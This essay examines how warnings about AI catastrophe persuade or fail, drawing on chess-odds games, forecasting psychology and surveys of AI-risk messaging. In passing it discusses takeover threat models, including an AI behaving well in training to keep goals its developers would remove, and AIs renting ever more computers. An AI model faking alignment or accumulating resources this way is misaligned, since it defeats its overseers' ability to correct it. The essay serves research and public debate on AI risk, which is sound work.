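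Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect player, so it isn't designed to exploit the mistakes of a weak one. Programmers later built versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, specially for games in which the machine starts with fewer pieces, and these were better opponents. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the version that plays without a queen.

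In the tournament, held in November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against people who ranged from strong club players to an International Master. The humans had an hour and a half each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved quickly and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on the usual computer measure of accuracy. Leela kept the positions so complicated that even players with a winning advantage eventually overlooked something. A 2026 contest included games in which the bot gives up both knights. The organiser wrote in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) that winning the prize would probably take one of the world's best grandmasters.

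An advantage that looked decisive against Stockfish was therefore far too small against a machine that had learned to exploit people. Anyone who had used the first experiment to estimate how many resources humanity needs would have been badly wrong. But a person can still win with a large enough advantage. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player describes beating Leela on the tenth or eleventh attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela had few tricks to try with so few pieces left, and the player concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there are many moves to search through.

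The real world offers far more moves than chess, including bribery, new inventions and persuading people on the other side to defect. These extra moves seem to favour the more intelligent side, but Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that they also make the world chaotic, so that beyond a certain point even a brilliant planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect intelligence to help most with short tasks that somebody can check, such as writing software or designing a bridge, and much less with plans that take years. They add that people will have AI tools of their own, so the fair comparison is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a company that AI runs entirely.

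Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. The heads of large companies had scored lower on average than doctors but earned three times as much, which they take to suggest that long-term leadership depends less on measurable intelligence. But pay is a poor measure of long-term planning, and differences between Swedish men are weak evidence about something far more intelligent than any of them. A reader who replied to *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, objected that they had dealt with only one mechanism. An AI might also behave well throughout training to keep a goal that its developers would otherwise remove, and it wouldn't have to be better than humans at running a company to do this.

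The comparison with chess shows that being unable to name a winning move doesn't mean there isn't one, but we can't use it to work out how much of an advantage in resources would be enough.

### Hard calls and easy calls

In a more general version of the same idea, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into *hard calls*, which nobody can make reliably, and *easy calls*, which anyone with the right knowledge can. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. We don't know which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but we know you won't win. We also know an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though we can't predict where each molecule will go.

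Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on which predictions about technology are easy. They say it is fairly easy to see that somebody will eventually do what the laws of physics allow, but very hard to say when. They don't claim to know what the headlines about AI will be in two years, but they do claim that what happens to us if somebody soon builds a superintelligence "can, with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their prediction that by default we lose control.

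The distinction is a good one, and it answers a critic who thinks that uncertainty about the steps must mean uncertainty about the result. But the outcomes in the lottery and ice examples are easy to predict for reasons that don't carry over to AI. We know how many lottery tickets there are and that the draw is random, and we know from physics and experience that ice melts in hot water. In both cases we have good grounds for saying that almost every possible course of events ends in the same way.

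Yudkowsky and Soares think almost every set of goals a superintelligence might acquire would be fatal to us. Even if they are right, training doesn't choose goals at random, so the number of dangerous goals matters less than how well developers can steer training towards safe ones. Similarly, if a friend at the lottery company tried to rig the draw for you, your chance of winning would depend much more on the friend's skill at cheating than on the number of losing tickets. The argument with Barnett and colleagues is about how well developers can steer training.

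According to Kraus's review in Lawfare, the easy call requires us to know how difficult alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If these questions are open, the call isn't easy yet. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, would add the word "probably" to its title. That claim is still alarming, but it is less certain than the prediction that an ice cube will melt.

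Critics can also be wrong about what seems obvious. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy must have thought this an easy call, but the laws of physics allowed the bomb, and his expertise was in a different kind of explosive.

### A checklist

These questions will usually show whether a dismissal of a warning about AI is fair:

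- *What does the critic think is false?* If the answer is only that the account sounds like fiction or sounds abstract, the critic has not yet disagreed with it.
- *Does every version of the warning need the part in dispute?* If not, the critic has refuted one scenario and should look at the others. If so, adding more scenarios is no answer.
- *What would change the critic's mind?* It should be something that people could produce if the danger were real, and before it was too late.
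- *Has anybody multiplied or added probabilities?* For a list of steps, check whether each number assumes that the earlier steps happened, and whether there are other routes. For a list of routes, look for a premise they share.
- *Is the complaint that nobody has described a convincing route?* Ask who has looked, what they knew, and whether they would have published what they found.
- *Would the defender's reply protect any claim whatever?* "The details are too dangerous to print" and "it would think of something" can both be true, but somebody with no argument at all could say either.

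## How detail changes belief

Psychologists have found that adding steps to a scenario can make people think it is more probable, even though each added step makes it less probable. But the details in the story of Sable and in *AI 2027* put some readers off, so people who warn about AI can't count on winning over sceptics by adding more dates, laboratories and viruses.

The kind of detail seems to matter. Most of the supporting experiments are about topics like floods, diseases, pets and flea bites, so they can suggest why some AI scenarios fail to persuade people but can't prove it.

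### When detail makes an event seem likelier

The best-known evidence that detail can make an event seem more probable comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 people, most of whom made forecasts for a living, estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, though both can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

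Students made the same mistake about a natural disaster. Half of a group of 245 students in British Columbia estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average answer was 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that the extra detail made an event seem more probable by supplying a cause. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that Mr F., picked at random for a health survey, had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Some 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged instead to an unrelated Mr G., and so couldn't help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack, only 29% of another group made the error.

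Adding a motive can have the same effect. Students read about Mr P., a convicted smuggler under police investigation, and ranked the possible findings by likelihood. When one of the findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among students whose list gave a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure was 50%.

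Tversky and Kahneman concluded from problems like this one that adding a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something people would think of anyway. A detail that clashes with the rest doesn't have this effect. People judged it less probable that a man was bored by music and also played jazz for a hobby than that either was true by itself.

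Some critics think people in these experiments were less confused than they seemed. A forecaster who reads about an invasion of Poland has been reminded of one way relations could break down, and may sensibly give a higher probability than a colleague who never thought of it. But this can't explain the answers about Mr F., because each student saw both options. Others suspect that people misunderstand the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that didn't use the word. They rolled a die with coloured faces, and 125 students could win $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up. About 65% chose a sequence that was one of the other options with an extra colour added in front, so the shorter sequence would have won every time theirs did.

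The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with that approach but not with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported that frequencies reduce the error. People can therefore avoid the error, but readers of an AI scenario seldom ask in how many of 100 possible futures it would come true.

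The experiment about Poland also didn't test what matters most to somebody giving a warning, which is whether reading about an invasion changed the forecasters' estimate of a suspension *from any cause*. The writer of a concrete scenario doesn't need readers to believe it. A reader might think the virus in forty cities very improbable and still become more worried about AI catastrophe by some other route.

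Experiments on imagination come closer to measuring how detail changes belief. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did students who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but didn't affect how many games they predicted it would win. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

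Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found something similar in 1982 when they asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. Homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe to it later. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues describe these findings in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012), a reprint of a 1985 paper. The effect may be stronger for some people than for others. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists a study in which imagining a personal scenario raised the perceived risk of catching a virus specifically among older adults.

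### When detail makes an event seem less likely

The usual explanation for these results is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Sherman and colleagues asked people to imagine catching a disease. Trying to imagine it made people think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture.

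Asking people to imagine more can backfire. Biswas and Keller (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found that consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than consumers who didn't. But as the number of reasons they had to imagine increased, the effect peaked and then declined. Biswas and Keller think each reason makes failure seem more likely, while the growing difficulty of thinking of another makes it seem less likely.

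Examples can lower people's estimate of how probable an event is, even when the writer supplies them. *Unpacking* an event means describing it by listing particular ways it could happen. In an earlier experiment, people gave a higher probability to "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "homicide", though the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. An influential theory held that unpacking could only raise an estimate or leave it unchanged, because it reminds people of possibilities.

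Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found a way to lower it. They gave 162 British and American students short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others estimated how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions are about the same possibility, but across the whole set of descriptions the answers differed:

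| How the question described the event | Average estimate (%) |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2 |
| A typical example, such as tarantulas | 57.3 |
| An untypical example, such as horses | 44.6 |

Other students saw the untypical examples beforehand, in a list of words to memorise, and then answered the question that had no example. Their average was 55.0%, so having horses in mind did not lower the estimate. The estimate fell only when the untypical example was part of what students were judging. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people understand a category as its typical members, so a typical example adds nothing and an untypical one lowers the estimate. They used only eight descriptions and had to discard one, but *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) again found that typical examples had no effect and untypical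 ones lowered estimates.

If people judge AI catastrophe the same way, "AI could kill everyone with self-copying nanotechnology, or in some other way" could sound less likely than "AI could kill everyone". A writer who adds "or in some other way" avoids the logical mistake of resting the whole case on nanotechnology, but may still fail to convince the reader.

Numbers can have a similar effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told 376 people that everybody had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, and asked them to mark how likely this seemed on a line without numbers. The average mark was 56.2 out of 100 among people who read about a single kind of flea, 61.1 among those who read a list of seven kinds, and 47.9 among those who read the same list with a small probability beside each flea, adding up to 58%.

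In another experiment, Karmarkar and Kupor described a medicine that gave headaches to 70% of people by acting on one protein. Some participants also read that it gave headaches to a further 0.001% by acting on another. Those participants rated a headache less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 instead of 7.5, even though the total risk they read about was slightly higher. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities make people dwell on why something won't happen. Ingendahl has since tested another explanation, that some people don't follow the rules of probability when they combine the numbers. On either explanation, a forecaster who published a separate small probability for each route to AI catastrophe might leave readers less worried than the total would justify.

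Familiar details can also make an event less believable, if readers would have thought of them without help. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which unpacking an event into its details often made it seem less likely, especially when those details were already easy to bring to mind. They attribute this to the extra effort of reading a more complex description, which people take as a sign that the event is improbable.

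### Whether calling a story fiction weakens it

Telling readers that a story is invented seems to do little to weaken its effect on their beliefs. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a girl murdered in a shopping mall, and told some that it was fact and others that it was fiction. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to it, and the label generally made no difference. A 2016 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found that stories modestly shift beliefs and attitudes, with mixed results on whether it matters that they are fictional.

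The science-fiction dismissal may still be harmful. Green and Brock's readers knew that murders happen and shopping malls exist, even when the story was labelled as fiction. When Guerrero-Saade calls a warning "sci-fi", he means that such things don't happen. A writer can probably label a scenario as invented without making it less persuasive, but may still struggle to persuade a reader who thinks the events are impossible.

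In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories that people knew were invented, because they had helped write them. An AI system asked participants about their lives, began a story in which something went wrong for them, and suggested phrases as they continued it. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to medical training. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

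The table shows how much more the personal stories changed people's answers than each alternative did, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

| Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Medical training: attitude to funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
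| Satellites: attitude to protecting them | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of the experts' stories alone. They made the risks feel closer by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations, but changed attitudes by only about −0.06 and 0.13. So an ordinary story can make a danger feel nearer with little effect on what people want to do about it.

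The personal stories about medical training also worked best on people who knew little about science funding, and hardly changed the attitudes of the rest. If warnings about AI work the same way, a scenario is more likely to sway someone who has never considered the danger than a critic such as Marcus, who has been arguing about it for years.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it, more than had watched any previous television film. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, hoping the film would win people over. Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would, and the publisher of the *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

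In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after *The Day After* on the evening of its broadcast. The film didn't transform their views of nuclear war or defence, and the one surprising change was that they rallied behind President Reagan. Overpeck also cites a poll in which people thought nuclear war less likely after watching. Helplines for distressed viewers received few calls.

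The film may have had effects that questions about policy did not detect. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, believed they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent one, yet more of them intended to try, especially those who had seen the film.

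Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so Schofield and Pavelchak credit part of the effect to the publicity. But without a group that had missed both the film and the controversy, it is hard to separate their effects from those of other events. Powell notes that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out, so a drop in later polls isn't good evidence that the film reassured anybody.

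Viewers also tended to fit the film to what they already believed. A television programme followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides. The family that favoured deterrence called the film propaganda, and the family that favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face to complacent people. Neither family could name a part of the film that supported or damaged its case. Reagan later wrote that the film had left him "greatly depressed", but he went on placing missiles in Europe.

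None of this shows that detailed AI scenarios won't work. Few people in 1983 needed convincing that nuclear war was possible. Everybody knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy a city, and in a 1981 poll three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. The film also concentrated on what a war would do to ordinary families. Its makers had turned down the Defense Department's help when the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for starting the war. Steinberg and Marcus are asking how AI would come to kill everyone, and the film passed over the equivalent question of how a nuclear war would start.

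### Which details might help a warning about AI

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a detail makes a danger more believable when it supplies a cause that readers accept at once but hadn't thought of. Obvious details may add only clutter, and details that readers find strange or hard to picture may make the whole danger seem less likely. *This is an inference from research on other subjects, and for AI it remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.*

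In the invented scenario of March 2029, the false names and the trick played on the laboratory resemble ordinary fraud, so under the hypothesis they should make the story more believable. Sable's cancer virus should make it less believable, because it resembles no disease that readers know. Alexander's alternative, in which people hand power to AI because it makes economic sense, should do better because it is easy to believe and many readers who expect a robot uprising won't have considered it.

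Robots are a problem for the hypothesis. Thanks to *The Terminator*, almost anyone can picture a robot army. If being easy to picture were enough, adding one would make a scenario more convincing, but it is probably the quickest way to get the scenario dismissed as science fiction. Perhaps a step has to be familiar from life rather than from films, but none of these experiments compared the two.

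How familiar a scenario seems depends on the reader and has no bearing on what AI will do. A writer who replaces a strange step with a familiar one may make a scenario more believable without making it more probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

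A fair test would divide readers into three groups. One would read only the general argument, another would also read a scenario made of familiar steps, and the third would read the argument and a scenario made of exotic steps. Everyone would then estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by any route, and those who had read a scenario would estimate its probability separately. If the hypothesis is right, readers of the familiar scenario should give a higher estimate for AI catastrophe than the group with no scenario, and readers of the exotic one should give a lower estimate. If both scenarios lowered the estimate, sceptics would be reacting to detail itself, and choosing better details wouldn't help.

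## What tests of AI-risk messages have found

Researchers have tested AI-risk messages on machine-learning experts, voters, blog readers and the audience at a book talk, but nobody seems to have compared a general argument with the same argument plus a concrete scenario.

The tests also measured different things. A message can change how probable people think AI catastrophe is (*belief*), how much AI worries them (*concern*), which laws they would back (*policy support*) or what they do about it (*action*). Changing one doesn't necessarily change the others. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% may want governments to ban superintelligence because they think 2% is too high. Someone who puts it at 60% may do nothing because they can't think of anything that would help.

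### Arguments and scenarios

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to comparing an argument with a scenario. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Each read one of four passages, assigned at random. In the first, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the argument that AI systems may not share our goals. The second was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The third came from an essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about the dangers of technologies other than AI, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

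Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but no passage had a clear effect, and Aschenbrenner's scenario shifted answers about as much as the *WIRED* article. When Field asked whether the passages were plausible and convincing, Russell's got the best ratings.

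Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the survey could probably have detected only a large effect. The passages also differed in much more than their level of detail. Readers may have preferred Russell's because it was an argument, because it was better written, or because they trusted him as a textbook author.

One participant saw no evidence in the reading, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is close to dismissing it as science fiction. Another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, which is a version of dismissing it as theorising. Yet 77% of the experts had agreed beforehand that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% had agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because people can exaggerate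 a danger that still deserves attention.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain power. Those who knew more about it were a little less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through an AI safety fellowship. They would tend to both know the term and be worried, which could produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated among the other experts.

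Scott Alexander ran a larger experiment in 2016, described in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. About 3,000 of the blog's readers each read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays covered the dangers of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether we live in a simulation. Overall, concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays did better than the placebo, but the differences among the four were too small to distinguish from chance. A month later, about two-thirds of the gain remained, although more than a third of the participants had dropped out.

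Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Before reading anything, people rated the chance that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 6.8 out of 10, and afterwards at 7.1. They were more doubtful that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year, which they rated at 4.8 before and 5.2 after. Steinberg's question of how AI would kill us therefore troubled these readers less than the question of how quickly it could gain the ability. They were not typical readers, since 60% already knew the subject fairly well and all of them had chosen to read Alexander. But the result suggests asking people which step they doubt before giving them a long account of how AI would kill them.

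### Who changes their mind

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that 89 of about 180 attendees answered both before and after the event. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer.

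How far people moved depended on how much they said they already knew. (The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

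The fall among experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The larger pattern is clearer, though Alexander's experiment gives it little support. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers who knew little about AI risk and by 0.5 points among all readers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Harvard survey is limited evidence. People who attend an evening talk about extinction are unusual, and this audience's median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would, and who later helped write up the results. Newcomers may also be easy to persuade of anything, and an equally good talk by Marcus might have lowered their estimates by just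 as much.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a second before-and-after comparison. It mainly tested whether people's views of AI change after they read descriptions that make it sound human. Among 815 Americans, the wording made little or no difference. Writers therefore have little reason to expect "the model decided" to alarm readers more than a less humanlike phrase would, at least after a single reading.

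To check that reading could change opinions at all, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of these people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI.

That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to warn about loss of control, but the evidence for it is weak. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change in answers, or the lack of it, may be due to the questions. The question about society was the same both times, so its result is the firmest. It suggests that a frightening packet can lower people's opinion of AI in general, but that doesn't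 mean it convinces them that AI could escape our control.

### Victims, fear and hope

Tabi Ward led an experiment on whether it helps to illustrate the dangers of AI with an individual victim. The team had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. One version of each story followed a victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem.

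*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, and that stories with an individual victim raised it more, but by only 0.06 points on the study's scale. The sample was large enough to detect differences too small to matter much. Readers also rated the individual stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted for the whole difference. Vividness is therefore a plausible explanation but not a proven one, because the researchers varied the victims and only measured vividness.

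The most compelling story was about somebody harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the rest came from news reports, so readers didn't mark it down for being hypothetical. But nerve agents exist and people have used them, so a reader has to accept much less to believe this story than the story of Sable.

In their advice about wording, Ward's team discussed a well-known thought experiment about what might go wrong if we told an AI to copy a strawberry down to the last cell. They thought it would be more effective to point out that AI systems able to do human work could earn money and rent more computers, until there were billions of them. This advice agrees with the hypothesis that familiar steps persuade better than exotic ones, but Ward's experiment didn't test that, because it compared victims rather than accounts of how AI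 might gain power.

Johanna Roniger tested the tone of a warning for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Her 1,200 American participants either were in a control group or read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or because it got out of control. One dwelt on the dangers, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

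The frightening article did most to raise people's ratings of existential risk. In the control group 2% gave the highest possible rating, compared with 9% of those who read this article. It would probably have done more if readers hadn't also found it less credible than the others. On policy the results were different:

- *Regulation.* All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it.
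- *A pause.* The frightening article did most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development.
- *Engagement.* Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say that they would read or talk about the risks.

Roniger advises caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something else in the text may have made the difference. If the results hold, the complaint that warnings about AI never tell people what to do deserves to be taken seriously, because a credible remedy may do as much for policy support as additional fear, though less for belief.

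### Company heads and a real incident

The most recent evidence comes from focus groups run by the firm Engagious. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a *dial test*, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

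The firm thought a script should begin with problems people already worry about, such as jobs and harm to children, then use the trust earned to introduce catastrophe, and finish with proposals for regulation. In July the catastrophic part relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (the head of Anthropic), because they run the companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

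In August Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect", and that dangers that had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

A real incident may well persuade people whom famous names can't, but the August script was different in other ways too. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have made people less likely to raise that objection. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The first claim had done poorly because users of AI didn't think it was true of themselves, and the second did much better. Participants who had just agreed with one part of the script may have been readier to believe the next.

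Engagious used no control group and doesn't report the number of participants. Testing four versions of the August script would separate the effects of the two most interesting changes, the incident and the acknowledgement of Hollywood. One version would include both, two would include one each, and the fourth would include neither. If the incident is what matters, the two versions that include it should do better whether or not they mention Hollywood.

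Participants responded to the Hugging Face story by naming films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, but they still took the danger more seriously. Engagious thinks the acknowledgement in the script gave them a familiar point of reference. This is a guess, because the test had no comparison group, but a resemblance to films may discredit a warning only when listeners have no real case to compare it with. That would help explain why people can easily picture robot armies and still find them unconvincing.

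The July tests, in which appeals to authority failed, also covered a narrow set of authorities. Musk, Altman and Amodei all profit from AI, which gives listeners some reason to suspect a sales pitch. The tests took place before Coxon resigned, so they didn't measure how conservatives would respond to a researcher who gave up a job to issue the same warning.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

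Swoboda and colleagues had to judge the distraction objection from individual cases and search trends. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection directly, in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

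Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across topics.

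In both experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, which gave a less certain result.

If such headlines distract people, those who read them should have cared less about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten than the control group did, but after a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi then ran the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, partly to check their earlier results, and the drop did not reappear. People thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

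This is the best evidence on the question, and it goes against the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about everything else. It doesn't show whether years of such coverage would have the same effect as five headlines. It also doesn't address the version of the objection made by Richards and colleagues, which was about the time of legislators and researchers, a tighter limit than the public's ability to worry about two things at once.

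### The proposal to campaign on present harms

Even if talk of extinction does no damage, it may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They do not dispute the danger, and they want stricter AI policy, including protection against extinction.

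In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most and which the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, which market researchers call *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating every message highly.

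Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

The method measures only relative preference. Somebody who found all 18 messages stirring would still have had to name the weakest in every set of four. The result therefore doesn't show that messages about extinction fail to worry people or that they put people off. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. But when the two were compared as reasons to sign a petition, people found jobs more persuasive.

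Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. The average for mental health fell sharply because of a single line about a good AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better or worse. Weapons of mass destruction came out in the middle, well ahead of existential risk, which suggests that mass death is not what puts people off. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about world security at the time may have helped the weapons messages.

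By "concrete" in their title, Trippenbach and colleagues mean a harm that people already know from their own lives, such as losing a job. The word could easily mislead someone deciding whether to write a scenario, because they class an AI takeover as abstract however detailed the account is. They also say that *AI 2027* is easy to dismiss because it feels unrealistic. They did not test a detailed catastrophe against a general one, so their result doesn't show whether a concrete scenario works better than a general argument.

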